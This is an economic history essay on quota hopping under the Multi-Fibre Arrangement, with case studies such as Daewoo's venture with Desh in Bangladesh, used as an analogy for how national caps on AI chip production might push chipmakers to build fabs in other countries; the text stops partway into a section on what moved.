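# Quota hopping under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement and its lesson for national caps on AI chip production

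## How textile quotas worked, and what a cap on AI chip production would be

Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement (MFA), an international framework that took effect in 1974, rich countries limited imports of textiles and clothing from individual exporting countries, most of them poor. The Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC) replaced it in 1995 and ended the quotas on 1 January 2005, but people often use "MFA" for the whole period. Because each limit applied to one exporting country, a clothing firm that had used up the quota in one country could keep selling by moving its sewing to another with unused quota or no limit, a practice economists call quota hopping.

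Some researchers who want governments to hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI have proposed limits on the output of AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI systems. If states divided such a limit among themselves, chipmakers might build their next factories in other countries, as garment makers did under textile quotas. No cap on AI chip output exists, so the textile record is only an analogy, and its value depends on how each system works.

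### From Japanese cotton to the end of quotas

*China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) traces the textile quotas to 1955, when the United States first imposed "voluntary" export restraints on Japanese textiles. In *The Multifiber Arrangement and the Management of International Textile Trade* (1989), the economist Thomas Grennes, a critic of the system, dates them to a five-year agreement on Japanese cotton in 1957. He partly blames American farm policy. From 1956 US cotton cost more at home than abroad, so foreign mills could buy it cheaply and ship it back as cloth. Japan supplied more than 60% of US cotton textile imports at the time. By the end of the 1950s Britain was limiting imports from Hong Kong, India and Pakistan.

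US imports from other countries then grew, and so did the pressure for protection in Europe. Governments responded with a Short-Term Arrangement on cotton textiles in 1961 and a Long-Term Arrangement that ran from 1962 to 1973. As trade in wool and synthetic fibres grew, they negotiated the MFA. Its text, GATT's *Arrangement Regarding International Trade in Textiles* (1973), covers wool, man-made fibres and cotton. The fourth version, in force from 1986, added silk, linen and ramie. The system widened more than once because trade had grown outside its coverage, first in other countries and then in other fibres.

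The MFA's quotas needed an exemption from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war treaty on trade in goods, which prohibited quotas and discrimination between countries. GATT allowed emergency protection against a harmful surge of imports, but only temporarily and against all suppliers alike. The MFA let an importer limit goods from particular countries, and on the looser ground of "market disruption", a term that Grennes complains nobody had defined precisely.

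The ATC dismantled the quotas in four steps. Importing countries had to bring products back under GATT rules in portions equal to 16% of their 1990 import volume in 1995, 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002 and the remaining 49% in 2005. They could choose which products went first, and they chose those whose release would do their own industries little harm. The ATC's product list included goods that had never faced a US quota, such as tents and life jackets, and the United States put those in the first step. According to *Textile Trade* (1996), an audit for Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), 89% of the American clothing products under quota in 1990 were to stay there until the final date, which importers called "the cliff". China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor body, in December 2001, so it received the first three steps together in January 2002.

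### The parts of a quota

Each quota limited how much of one product group an importing country would accept from one exporting country in a year. Grennes gives men's and boys' cotton knit shirts from Hong Kong as a typical example. The limit applied to the country the goods came from, regardless of who owned the factory.

In the United States, an interagency committee watched import and production figures. When imports of a product surged and domestic output fell, the committee could vote to issue a "call", a request for consultations with the exporting government. A quota could follow even without that government's consent. GAO examined 166 calls from 1990 to 1995 and found that in the median case US production had fallen by 6.4% over a year while comparable imports had risen by 9.6%. The committee used no fixed threshold. It could act against a new supplier, but usually did so only after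 that supplier's exports had grown.

Limits on gloves and dresses are hard to add up without a common unit, so the US system converted all quantities into square metres of fabric. A dozen pairs of women's cotton trousers counted as 14.9 square metres, a dozen cotton dressing gowns as 42.6, and a dozen pairs of wool gloves as 1.8.

The US government tracked how much of each quota had been used. Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott's *Data Appendix for "China's Experience under the Multifiber Arrangement"* (2010) reproduces a page of the 1991 records for Bangladesh. One line, for dresses of cotton and man-made fibre, gives the base quota for the period, any adjustment, the adjusted quota, the imports charged against it, and the percentage used. The two kinds of dress shared one limit, so Bangladeshi factories could ship any mix of them within it.

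The base quota grew each year at a rate fixed in advance. Early versions of the MFA guaranteed exporters at least 6% growth a year. Brambilla and colleagues find that US quotas grew by an average of 6% a year between 1984 and 2004, but China's grew by only 1 to 2%. After 1995 the ATC raised the growth rates, so a quota that had been growing at 6% a year grew at 6.96%, then 8.7%, and finally about 11%.

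Exporting countries also had some room to move quantities around:

- A country could borrow from next year's quota for the same product (carryforward). Macau did this in 1997 with 20,419 square metres' worth of men's knit shirts, and its 1998 quota shrank by the same amount.
- It could use up part of last year's unfilled quota (carryover).
- It could shift quantity from one product group to another within the year (swing).

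Each of these three devices had a ceiling. In 2002 China had a base quota of 2.6 million square metres for duck, a heavy canvas-like fabric. Carryover added 2% and swing added 5%, which raised the limit to about 2.8 million. None of the devices allowed one country to lend quota to another, so a firm that wanted to use Macau's spare allowance had to produce there.

The exporting government usually chose which of its firms could ship under the quota and issued them licences. Hong Kong let firms trade these licences on an open market. China's trade ministry auctioned a small share and handed out the rest largely on past performance, including whether a firm had filled at least 90% of its previous allotment. Where a quota held back sales, the licences were worth money because the shortage kept the price above the cost of supply. Economists call the extra income from that gap quota rent.

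Many quotas did not restrict exports. Analysts usually judge whether a quota did so by its fill rate, the share of the adjusted quota that a country used in a year. Brambilla and colleagues follow US practice and treat a quota as binding, meaning that it kept exports below what producers would otherwise have sold, when the fill rate exceeds 90%. The cut-off is a convention, but moving it to 80% or 95% does not much change the ranking of countries. A low fill rate can also mislead, because a government that allocates licences badly may leave quota unused while some of its firms need more. The three economists checked the measure against the price of Chinese export licences from 1999 to 2004. A fill rate ten percentage points higher was associated with a licence cost, expressed as a tax on exports, about 21% higher, which is decent support for the measure, at least for China.

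Their figures for nine exporters to the United States show how unevenly the limits fell.

| Exporting country | Product groups under a limit, 1990–2004 | Overall fill rate, 1984–2004 | Share of quotas binding, 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 61% | 88% | 64% |
| South Korea | 53% | 63% | 30% |
| Taiwan | 51% | 63% | 30% |
| Hong Kong | 46% | 75% | 42% |
| India | 22% | 87% | 65% |
| Bangladesh | 20% | 88% | 81% |
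| Jamaica | 15% | 20% | 2% |
| Guatemala | 4% | 73% | 45% |
| Honduras | 4% | 25% | 0% |

A factory owner in Honduras could add a production line without coming near a limit, while one in China often could not. The pooled figures also obscure a decline over time in East and Southeast Asia outside China, where about 60% of quotas were binding in 1985 and fewer than 20% in 2004.

### A system without a total

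Between 1984 and 2004 the United States signed textile agreements with 71 countries. It negotiated specific limits, the strictest type of quota, on 149 product groups, each covering about seventeen customs codes. Seven of the 71 countries never faced a specific limit. In May 1996, by GAO's count, the United States had 884 quotas in place against 44 countries. That was about twenty per country out of 148 product categories, so even a country with an agreement could usually export many products freely.

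A country without an agreement had no limit. Rich exporters such as Italy, West Germany and the United Kingdom were exempt by design, and Japan was the only developed country that faced US quotas. Many poor countries had no limit because they did not yet export enough for anyone to object. Some exporters had a ceiling on several product groups combined, but each ceiling still applied to a single country. The MFA set no total for the world, or even for one importer's purchases from all sources. When a new supplier appeared, its sales added to everyone else's until the importer negotiated or imposed another quota.

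American textile producers tried to close the gap. In 1988 Congress passed a bill that would have set global quotas on US textile and clothing imports, including those from previously exempt rich countries, and limited their growth to 1% a year. The European Community had threatened to retaliate against global quotas. President Reagan vetoed the bill and Congress failed to override him, so quotas continued to be set country by country until 2005. Over those decades, producers shifted some of their work to places with looser quotas or preferential access to rich markets, according to *TNCs and the Removal of Textiles and Clothing Quotas* (2005), a study by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. By 2003 more than 140 economies were making textiles or clothing for export.

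### What a cap on AI chips would limit

An AI chip passes through several factories. It starts in a fab, a plant that builds circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. This fab makes the logic chip, which does the calculating. Printing the finest patterns requires an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of very short wavelength. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the logic chip fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging plants cut the finished chips from the wafer, join logic to memory and mount the result for use. The last steps are testing and assembly into servers.

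Few firms can do the hardest steps in making AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. They think only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory. They add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Chip production is still far more concentrated than the textile industry, with its exporters in more than 140 economies.

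The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has published a draft treaty. One clause would let a council, initially made up of the United States and China, limit the total number of AI chips produced each year. The draft does not divide that total among states. The hypothetical case compared here with the Multi-Fibre Arrangement goes further and gives each state a national allocation, a share of the capped output that factories on its territory may produce.

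A production cap would apply to every chip a factory made, whoever bought it, whereas a textile quota under the MFA limited only sales into a particular market. A Hong Kong shirtmaker with no American quota left could still make shirts for customers at home, or in any country that had not limited them. Existing US export controls on AI chips are closer to the textile quotas, since they restrict who may receive the chips but not how many are made.

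A cap would also need a unit. If it limited the number of chips, manufacturers would have a reason to make each chip bigger and more powerful, much as clothing exporters moved to more expensive garments when quotas were counted by the dozen. Elsewhere in their draft, Scher and colleagues measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 processor. A production cap could use the same unit to compare different chips, roughly as textile quotas used square metres to compare trousers and gloves.

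Suppose states agreed to cap world production at ten million H100-equivalents a year, with five million for state A, three million for B and two million for C. Fabs in A already produce their full five million, while those in B produce only two million. A chipmaker based in A could build a fab in B and use the spare million, as garment firms did when they sought out unfilled quotas. World output would rise but stay within the agreed ten million.

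State D is a harder case because it has no allocation. Under the MFA, a country without a quota could export as much as it could sell. If the ten million is a true global total, D's allowance is zero and any output from D breaks the agreement. If the agreement binds only A, B and C, a fab in D can produce without limit, and the ten million no longer caps world production. A single AI chip may also combine logic from A with memory from B in a package assembled in C, so the agreement would have to specify which state's allocation the chip counts against before anyone could judge compliance.

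## Why limits set by country move production

A firm that cannot expand at home will build in another country only if the new factory earns back what it costs. Limits set by country make that easier because they raise the price of the product, and a factory outside the limit can sell at the higher price without a licence. How much this adds to total output depends on how governments write the limit.

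### Quota rent

*Comment on "China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement"* (Francois 2010) gives the standard account of quota rent, the extra income that made export licences valuable. A binding quota leaves less of the product on the importing market than buyers want at the old price. Buyers bid the price up, and the firms with export licences collect the difference.

Francois notes that this difference also works like a tax on exports. A firm without a licence has to buy one before it can ship. Where licences are tradable, a firm that received its licence free bears the same cost, because it could have sold the licence instead of using it.

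In Hamilton's collection *Textiles Trade and the Developing Countries* (1990), the economists Will Martin and Suphat Suphachalasai draw the total rent as a rectangle whose width is the quota and whose height is the gap between the price in the restricted market and the price elsewhere. If shirts sell for $8 in the restricted market and $5 elsewhere, a quota of ten million shirts a year creates an annual rent of $30 million.

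Hong Kong had an open market in quota licences, so the rent can be measured from their prices. Irene Trela and John Whalley, also writing in Hamilton's collection, reproduce licence prices for clothing sent to the United States in 1983 and early 1984. On average, a licence cost 42% of the garment's export price excluding the licence. The figure was 15% for women's shirts of man-made fibre, 63% for women's cotton trousers and 120% for wool sweaters, so a sweater maker had far more reason than a shirtmaker to produce elsewhere.

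Licence prices may not capture the whole rent. In *Rent Sharing in the Multi-Fibre Arrangement*, Krishna, Erzan and Tan compared the American price of clothing with the Hong Kong price, including the licence and adjusted for tariffs and transport. The two prices would match in a fully competitive market, but they differed, and the economists conclude that US importers kept a substantial part of the rent. A factory owner considering a move therefore has to look at what buyers will pay the factory, which can be well below what the shortage is worth to them.

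Rent also changes over time, because a quota grows at a fixed rate while costs and demand do not. Chinese clothing quotas in the US market grew by 41% between 1994 and 2004, while the Chinese economy grew by about 170%. Francois reports estimates that the hidden export tax on Chinese clothing rose from 43% to 48% of the export price over roughly the same years, even though the quotas were due to be phased out. MacDonald's *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement* cites lower estimates, based on licence prices, which put the effect on China's trade at the equivalent of a 20 to 30% import tariff. The exact level is uncertain, but on either estimate a producer could manufacture elsewhere at noticeably higher cost and still earn more.

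### When a second factory pays

The economists in Hamilton's collection mostly describe relocation in words. Ordinary investment arithmetic turns it into a condition. Moving pays when

Σ (pₜ − cₜ) × qₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ > K, adding up the years from t = s to t = e.

The symbols are:

- t is the year, counted from the day the firm commits its money.
- pₜ is the price the factory receives for one unit in year t.
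- cₜ is the cost of making one unit in the new country and delivering it, including any tariff but leaving out the cost of the plant.
- qₜ is the number of units the plant makes in that year.
- r is the yearly discount rate, which makes later income count for less.
- s is the first year of production, and e is the last year in which the plant can sell at a profit.
- K is the cost of the plant, paid at the start.

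The condition does not include the cost at home, because the old factory can keep filling the home quota and the firm is deciding only where to make additional units. Each additional unit made at home needs a licence, and the price of that licence rises until it equals the gap between the selling price and the home cost. The new country requires no licence, so the firm keeps the quota rent minus the extra cost of producing there.

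In an invented example, a garment sells for $8 in the restricted market. It costs $5 to make at home, plus $3 for a home licence. In a country without a quota, it costs $6 to make. A plant there costs $1 million and makes one million garments a year.

A home producer who must buy a licence earns nothing on an additional garment, because the $5 production cost and the $3 licence add up to the $8 price. The relocated producer earns $2 a garment, or $2 million a year, and recovers the cost of the plant in six months. A rent of this size is plausible, since the $3 licence is 60% of the home cost, close to the 63% that Hong Kong firms paid for women's cotton trousers.

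Sewing costs more in the new country in this example, so nobody would build the $6 plant without a quota. A country with low wages can still be the more expensive place to sew. MacDonald points out that textile and clothing workers in India and Bangladesh earned about half as much as those in China, but that China's infrastructure gave it higher productivity and more punctual delivery. Vincent Cable, who studied Commonwealth exporters for Hamilton's collection, observed that industries started by quota hopping were likely to be high-cost and uncompetitive once the original stimulus had gone.

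Delay matters mainly because it uses up the time the quota has left. Suppose the plant takes three years to build and the discount rate is 10%. The first year's $2 million then arrives at the end of the fourth year and is worth about $1.37 million today, which still covers the cost of the plant. But if the quotas end three months after the plant opens, it will have earned only $500,000 at the old price, half of what it cost. A fab costs far more and takes longer to build, so delay and cost matter more to a chipmaker.

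The outcome also depends on how the advantage ends. If governments abolish the quotas, home producers expand and the price falls towards $5. The relocated factory then loses $1 on every garment and closes. If the importing country instead puts a quota on the new host, the factory goes on earning $2 a garment, provided the limit matches what it already ships and its owner gets the licences. The next firm to arrive then finds the quota already used up. This rewards firms for moving early and gives them a reason to avoid a host whose exports are already attracting attention. Trela and Whalley mention Sri Lanka in 1977–78 and Bangladesh in late 1985 as places where harsher quotas held back foreign investment.

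Relocation can also weaken the incentive to relocate, because each new factory adds supply, which lowers the price. With the other figures unchanged, the example works out as follows.

| Price of a garment | Price of a home licence | Margin in the new country | Time to recover the plant cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | 6 months |
| $7.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 1 year |
| $6.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 | 2 years |
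| $6.10 | $1.10 | $0.10 | 10 years |
| $6.00 | $1.00 | none | never |

If anyone can build a plant in the new country, the price should settle a little above $6, enough to cover the plant's cost. The home licence is then worth little more than $1. The quota still limits home producers, but it no longer does much to keep the product scarce.

### Limits on some countries

When governments restrict only certain exporters, the rules do not stop the total from growing. *The Effects of Protection on Domestic Output* (Baldwin and Green, 1988) describes a case in which such a quota achieves nothing even if no factory moves. Suppose an importing country wants 100 units of a standard product and limits one supplier to 40, while producers in unrestricted countries already sell 70 on the world market. Together they can supply 110 units, more than the country wants. The unrestricted producers switch to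 the protected market, and the restricted supplier sells to their former customers.

That result requires a large unrestricted supply from the start. Baldwin and Green add that where the supply is smaller, firms can still weaken the quota by sending goods through unrestricted countries or moving production there.

American footwear imports are an example from outside textiles. In 1977 the United States negotiated limits on footwear from Taiwan and South Korea. Within a year, imports from those two countries fell from 225 million pairs to 148 million, while imports from everywhere else rose from 142 million to 225 million. Total imports rose slightly, from 367 million pairs to 373 million.

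The other case concerns colour televisions. A 1977 agreement cut Japan's exports to about 70% of their 1976 level, and by 1978 Japan's share of the US market had dropped from 18.7% to 10.8%. Taiwan and South Korea raised theirs from 1.5% to 7.2%, so the total import share fell only from 21.3% to 20.9%. The United States then negotiated limits with Taiwan and South Korea too, and in 1979 the import share fell to 13.7%. Extending the limits therefore reduced imports, at least for a while, although sales from Mexico and Singapore kept rising. Japanese and Taiwanese firms also invested in assembly plants inside the United States, because many of the components could still enter freely.

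Import figures record where goods came from but not who owned the factory. Some of the growth in other countries must have come from local rivals who took the business. There is also evidence that the diversion in textiles was modest. Refik Erzan, Junichi Goto and Paula Holmes, in Hamilton's collection, found that the MFA did restrict exports from developing countries as a group, and that less established exporters without limits gained only marginally from the limits on others. Limits on some countries leave the total uncapped, but newcomers will not necessarily replace everything the limits keep out.

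Baldwin and Green also explain why governments so often choose limits set by country. Officials can arrange them quickly and avoid a dispute with exporters whose sales have not grown much. Even the restricted country may not object strongly, since its firms collect the quota rent and can shift production elsewhere. The domestic industry then has to lobby for protection against one country after another while output in the unrestricted countries expands.

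### A total for all countries

When a global total is divided among all states, moving production can raise world output only up to that total. Suppose states agree on a total of 100 units and give 60 to A, 30 to B and 10 to C. Producers in A and B use their full shares, but C makes only 2, so world output is 92. A firm from A can build in C as long as production there is profitable at the going price, which can raise world output to 100 but no further. Once C's share is full, a newcomer needs a licence from an existing holder, just as it would have at home.

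No factory would have to move if countries could trade their shares. C could sell its spare 8 units to A, and output would reach the same 100. The MFA did not allow such transfers.

Firms have an incentive to move because the total is divided by country. If the 100 units were open to producers anywhere, building in C would give a firm no extra access. Canada and Norway both used undivided global quotas on clothing in the late 1970s. Trela and Whalley report that imports shifted from smaller suppliers to Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan, which is roughly what one would expect when exporters in all countries compete for the same allowance.

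Dividing a total limit among countries can also make it more restrictive, since producers in one country can't use another country's unused share. *The (Non‐) Equivalence of Quantitative Restrictions*, a theoretical article, concludes that country shares may lead to higher prices and lower imports than an undivided total. Higher prices in turn make it more attractive to build factories wherever a share is still available.

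The ceiling rises if newcomers receive allowances on top of it. If each state that opens its first factory gets 5 extra units, three newcomers raise the permitted total from 100 to 115, and firms have a reason to build in each of them even while C still has room under its limit. Negotiators could instead take the 15 units out of existing shares, which would keep the total at 100 but require A, B and C to accept smaller allocations.

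The MFA set no global total, but it favoured smaller exporters, whose quotas started low and grew faster. According to Francois, US clothing quotas grew between 1994 and 2004 by 17% for Hong Kong, 116% for India and 168% for Bangladesh. If a quota of 90 grew at Hong Kong's rate and a quota of 10 at Bangladesh's, the permitted total would rise from 100 to about 132 in ten years, and more than half of the increase would come from the country with the smaller quota.

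### Low quotas and unused quotas

A firm looking for room to expand needs a country with unused quota, which even a country with a large quota may not have. In 2004, the last year of the system, Taiwan and India had equal quotas for cotton trousers exported to the US. The table in MacDonald lists 1.5 million dozen pairs for each, although his text gives around 1 million. Taiwan used 70% of its quota and India used 96%. On the table's figures, that left about 450,000 dozen pairs unused in Taiwan and only about 60,000 in India.

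Most of the spare quota was therefore in Taiwan, where trousers were expensive to make. Taiwan's economy had moved on to more sophisticated products, and trouser makers had to compete for workers and capital with industries that paid better. India's quota reflected its position at least a decade earlier, when its policies favoured village handweavers and cheap cloth for the home market, and it often left quotas unfilled. India turned towards exports from the early 1990s, but the old negotiations still determined how many trousers it could sell to the United States. In the first nine months of 2005, after the quotas ended, US imports of trousers from India doubled while those from Taiwan fell by 2%.

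The pattern was the reverse in 1982, when Taiwan used 106.5% of its US quotas and India used 75.3%, according to figures that Trela and Whalley reproduce. The comparison is loose because the figures average across all textile and clothing products and do not adjust for quota that countries borrowed or shifted between products. Still, they fit MacDonald's explanation that allocations stayed the same while costs changed.

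The same problem could arise in state C. Its 8 spare units attract a factory only if producing there costs less than the price. If C left its share unused because production there is expensive, output may stay at 92. A tighter cap would raise the price and could make production profitable even in C.

Unused quota can also be a misleading sign that a limit isn't restricting trade. China filled only 84% of its 2004 quota for trousers, below the usual 90% test for a binding limit. Yet US imports of Chinese trousers rose by 1,094% in the first nine months of 2005, so the quota had evidently held back a great deal of trade. MacDonald does not explain the discrepancy.

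Trela and Whalley give some general reasons why quota can go unused while firms want more of it. The European Community divided some quotas among its member countries, and an exporter could not use the spare allowance for one member to meet demand in another. Some exporting countries also faced an overall limit that was smaller than the sum of their separate product quotas. For Pakistan's exports to the United States in 1983, the difference was 13.4%, so its firms could reach the overall limit before they had filled the quotas for individual products.

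## Case histories of garment factories that moved

The best-documented case of quota hopping began in 1978, when the South Korean conglomerate Daewoo agreed to help a new Bangladeshi firm, Desh Garments, make clothing for export. Ten years later Bangladesh had nearly 700 garment factories and faced US quotas of its own. Such histories show who paid for a move, how long it took and which parts of the business stayed behind. They are less reliable evidence of why firms moved, since many countries with spare quota also had low wages or tariff preferences.

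### Daewoo and Desh

Daewoo began as a garment exporter in 1967, and textiles and clothing still made up about half of its exports in 1978. By the time of the talks on its Bangladesh venture, Korean wages were rising and South Korea had reached its quota, according to KALW's *Nixon And Kimchi*, a radio report that draws on participants' memories. *Export Catalysts in Low-Income Countries*, a 1990 World Bank paper by Rhee and Belot, describes the venture as a way for Daewoo to keep selling Korean fabric. Bangladesh had no quota, so shirts sewn there from Korean cloth could enter the United States and Europe without limit. It also had almost no clothing export industry, and local firms made garments such as saris for the home market (Eaton 2012).

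Desh's founder, Noorul Quader, was a former senior official in the Bangladeshi government. He and Daewoo signed a five-year contract on 4 July 1978. Its main terms were:

- Daewoo would train Desh's staff in Korea, supply machinery and fabric, help start up the plant and sell what it made.
- Desh would manage production, with advice from Daewoo.
- Desh would pay Daewoo 3% of its sales for training and supervision, and another 5% for marketing.

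Daewoo bought no shares in Desh and lent it only short-term credit for fabric and other materials. But KALW reports that Daewoo agreed to invest in the factory, and some other accounts call it a joint venture. Rhee and Belot's account is probably more reliable, because they describe the contract in detail and Rhee had interviewed people in Bangladesh.

Desh's plant was cheap. Yunus and Yamagata (2012), in *The Garment Industry in Bangladesh*, put the investment at $1.3 million for six production lines, 600 workers and a capacity of five million garments a year. Desh's first 43,000 shirts sold for about $56,000, or $1.30 each. At that price, full output would have brought in $6.5 million a year, and a profit of 26 cents a shirt would have repaid the investment in a year.

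Daewoo risked even less. Desh owned the factory and bought the machines, so Daewoo's plant cost, K in the investment condition set out earlier, was close to zero. At full output, the two fees would have earned Daewoo roughly half a million dollars a year, on top of its income from fabric and machinery.

Desh recruited 130 people with no experience of garment making, 14 of them women, and sent them to Daewoo's factory in Pusan. It intended 97 to become production supervisors and four to become managers, so most would be able to teach others when they returned. After lectures and practice on the machines, the trainees spent 13 weeks making finished garments on the factory's production lines. KALW reports 128 trainees and six months of training. The contract specified six months, but a timetable that Daewoo supplied to Rhee and Belot runs for eight, from April to November 1979. None of these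 accounts explains why the trainee numbers differ.

The trainees went home in December 1979 with three Daewoo engineers, who installed the machines. Production began in April 1980, 21 months after the contract, and the first shirts left the country before the fiscal year ended in June. Daewoo sent 15 specialists in all, each for three to six months, and had withdrawn them by March 1981. Another Korean firm, Youngone, formed a company with a Bangladeshi partner in 1980 and shipped its first jackets to Sweden that December.

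Desh still sold its shirts through Daewoo in Korea. Fakhruzzaman (2025), in *Four Decades in the Global Apparel Value Chain*, explains that a foreign buyer sent Daewoo a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller ships the goods. Daewoo then opened a second letter of credit for Desh. Desh shipped the shirts straight to the buyer, but Daewoo paid for them.

The venture also needed help from the Bangladeshi government. Import bans and high duties kept out foreign fabric, and local mills were inefficient and unreliable. In the early 1980s the government introduced special bonded warehouses, which let factories that exported all their output import fabric duty-free. Rhee and Belot believe Daewoo and Desh did much to bring about this change. Local banks also began to finance imported fabric against a firm's export orders. Materials could exceed 65% of a garment's cost, so this financing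 let people with little capital start a factory.

### From one factory to thousands

Yunus and Yamagata report that 115 of the 130 trainees eventually left Desh to start their own firms or join other new ones. Mottaleb and Sonobe add in *An Inquiry into the Rapid Growth of the Garment Industry in Bangladesh* (2011) that many became traders, who found foreign buyers for local factories and guided inexperienced owners through their first orders. In 2005–06, Mottaleb and Sonobe surveyed 40 traders and 92 knitwear manufacturers. Only 17.5% of the traders and 6.5% of the manufacturers had received formal training abroad, so by then most owners had learned the business inside Bangladesh.

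The export figures below for the years up to 1987–88 come from Rhee and Belot and include some textiles. The later figures and most of the factory counts come from Mottaleb and Sonobe.

| Fiscal year | Garment factories | Exports, US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | no count | 4 |
| 1981–82 | no count | 8 |
| 1982–83 | 47 (end of 1982) | 11 |
| 1983–84 | 134 | 32 |
| 1984–85 | 384 to 632 | 117 |
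| 1985–86 | no count | 132 |
| 1986–87 | no count | 300 |
| 1987–88 | 685 | 431 |
| 1991–92 | 1,163 | 1,180 |
| 1995–96 | 2,353 | 2,550 |
| 1999–2000 | 3,200 | 4,350 |
| 2004–05 | 4,107 | 5,170 |
| 2007–08 | 4,740 | 10,700 |

The count of 47 comes from Banglapedia's encyclopedia entry *Garment Industry*. For 1984–85, Fakhruzzaman counts 384 factories, Banglapedia 587, and Yunus and Yamagata 632. The sources may use different definitions, but all three figures imply that the number of factories at least nearly tripled in a year.

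Daewoo started Bangladesh's garment industry while looking for spare quota, and other Korean and East Asian companies followed to escape their own quotas. From the late 1980s, however, local producers and traders accounted for most of the growth, and by the early 2000s the industry no longer depended on Daewoo. UNCTAD cites an estimate that Bangladeshi companies or families then owned 95% of the garment factories outside the special export zones.

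### Importers extend the quotas

Bangladesh soon faced limits. Trela and Whalley date the harsher quotas there to late 1985, while Mottaleb and Sonobe give 1986. By then, Desh had been exporting for five or six years and hundreds of other factories had opened. The United States and Canada imposed the quotas, but the European Community left its market open.

Bangladesh's exports still more than tripled between 1985–86 and 1987–88. The country received more generous quotas than India or Sri Lanka, and it could sell without limit in Europe. In the US, most of its product groups had no quota, but the quotas it did face were usually binding.

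The quotas also protected Bangladesh's market share from bigger rivals, so it had reason to worry about the quotas ending. UNCTAD records that in October 2004 Bangladesh, Mauritius, Madagascar, Sri Lanka and three other countries asked the WTO to study the costs of ending quotas. China and India opposed the request. A country that gains factories because others face limits can later defend those limits.

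Many economists expected Bangladesh to lose when the quotas ended. One influential forecast, which Yunus and Yamagata summarise, was that its clothing exports would fall by between 6% and 18%. They instead doubled in three years. This may be partly because the European Union and the United States negotiated new limits on Chinese clothing in 2005, which lasted until 2008. But Bangladesh's exports kept growing after those limits ended, and by 2019 it had 7.9% of world clothing exports, second only to China. Its record contradicts Vincent Cable's expectation that industries started by quota hopping would be uncompetitive without the original stimulus.

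### Five other host countries

**Nepal** offers clearer evidence that quotas mattered. Its garment industry began to grow after 1983, when US quotas on India pushed orders across the border. UNCTAD reports that making clothes in Nepal cost as much as 25% more than in India or Bangladesh, and that Nepalese factories took three times as long as Indian ones to fill an order, so neither wages nor efficiency can explain why buyers went there. Foreign investment in Nepal averaged only $8.3 million a year across all industries in the 1990s, so most of the growth probably came from Nepalese firms taking Indian firms' orders rather than from Indian firms building plants there.

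Foreign companies, mostly from Taiwan, China, Hong Kong and South Korea, owned almost all of **Cambodia's** roughly 200 garment factories. The factories employed about 235,000 people in 2003, and the American retailer Gap bought some 40% of the country's clothing exports. Production reportedly cost 25% more than in China. The United States offered to increase Cambodia's quota by up to 14% if International Labour Organization inspections found that working conditions had improved. The United States thus used quota to attract production to Cambodia as well as to limit it.

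In **Mauritius**, Hong Kong firms built up the industry during the 1970s and 1980s. UNCTAD links the foreign investment to buyers looking for new suppliers because quotas and other trade barriers restricted their old ones. Local firms later came to dominate, but the biggest producers for the US market were still branch plants of companies from Hong Kong or Shanghai. The large factories that produced for American buyers brought in workers as well as managers from abroad. Foreign contract workers, most of them Chinese women, made up a quarter of their workforce.

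The garment factories that moved to **Madagascar** had often moved once before. Mauritian companies expanded there in the late 1990s because labour at home had become scarce and expensive. Two Hong Kong firms that already had plants in Mauritius, Novel Denim and Crystal, opened factories in Madagascar in 1997, and Novel closed its plant five years later. By 2002 the industry employed 80,000 people. Mauritian firms accounted for 40% of those jobs, East Asian firms for 30%, and French and local owners together for 10%.

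South African companies were the first to move factories to **Lesotho**, in the early 1980s. They wanted cheaper labour, better access to European markets and a way around the sanctions on apartheid South Africa. Taiwanese firms later took the lead. Half of the 30 large foreign clothing and footwear plants that UNCTAD lists for 2002 had opened in 2000 or later. The African Growth and Opportunity Act, a US law passed in 2000, had just let Lesotho and other African countries export clothing to the United States free of quotas and of tariffs that averaged 17%.

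US clothing imports from the five main African suppliers, including Lesotho, Madagascar and Mauritius, rose by 66% between 1999 and 2001, while European imports from the same countries rose by only 6%. This is good evidence that the American law drew production to Africa, but it does not separate the effect of the quota exemption from that of the tariff exemption.

### Companies with factories in many countries

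Some firms relocated so often that they ended up with plants in several countries. Esquel, a Hong Kong shirtmaker founded in 1978, had factories in China, Malaysia, Mauritius, Sri Lanka and Vietnam in the early 2000s, and had already left the Philippines and Jamaica. Nien Hsing, the Taiwanese company that made more jeans than any other in the world, had plants in Lesotho, Swaziland, Mexico and Nicaragua. Such a firm could respond to a new quota by sending its next order to a factory it already owned instead of building one.

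These companies often used what UNCTAD calls triangle manufacturing. An American or European buyer placed its order with a firm it already knew in Hong Kong or Taiwan. That firm assigned the sewing to a factory it owned or hired in a third country, and the factory shipped the clothes directly to the buyer. Daewoo's arrangement with Desh had worked much the same way.

The same mobility let firms leave. In 2003, more than a year before the last quotas ended, several foreign companies, including Novel, announced that they would close their operations in Mauritius, partly because of competition from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Cambodia. Carry Wealth, a Taiwanese group with a plant in Lesotho, shifted production before 2005 towards countries whose clothing faced little or no US tariff.

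When quotas on cotton headwear ended, the Dominican plants that made it shut down altogether. This is a rare direct record of what happened after a quota was removed. UNCTAD, writing as the last quotas expired, could only forecast the effects on the wider industry. It expected that many small Nepalese firms might not survive and thought Cambodia's prospects were unclear. Fakhruzzaman, writing later, finds that Cambodia, Vietnam and Myanmar gained market share after 2005, while exports shrank in many African and Latin American countries. Cambodia's gains suggest that its cost disadvantage against China was smaller than reported or mattered less to buyers than expected.

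### What moved and what stayed

In Bangladesh, the work that moved first was cutting, sewing and finishing. Other parts of the business followed at different speeds.

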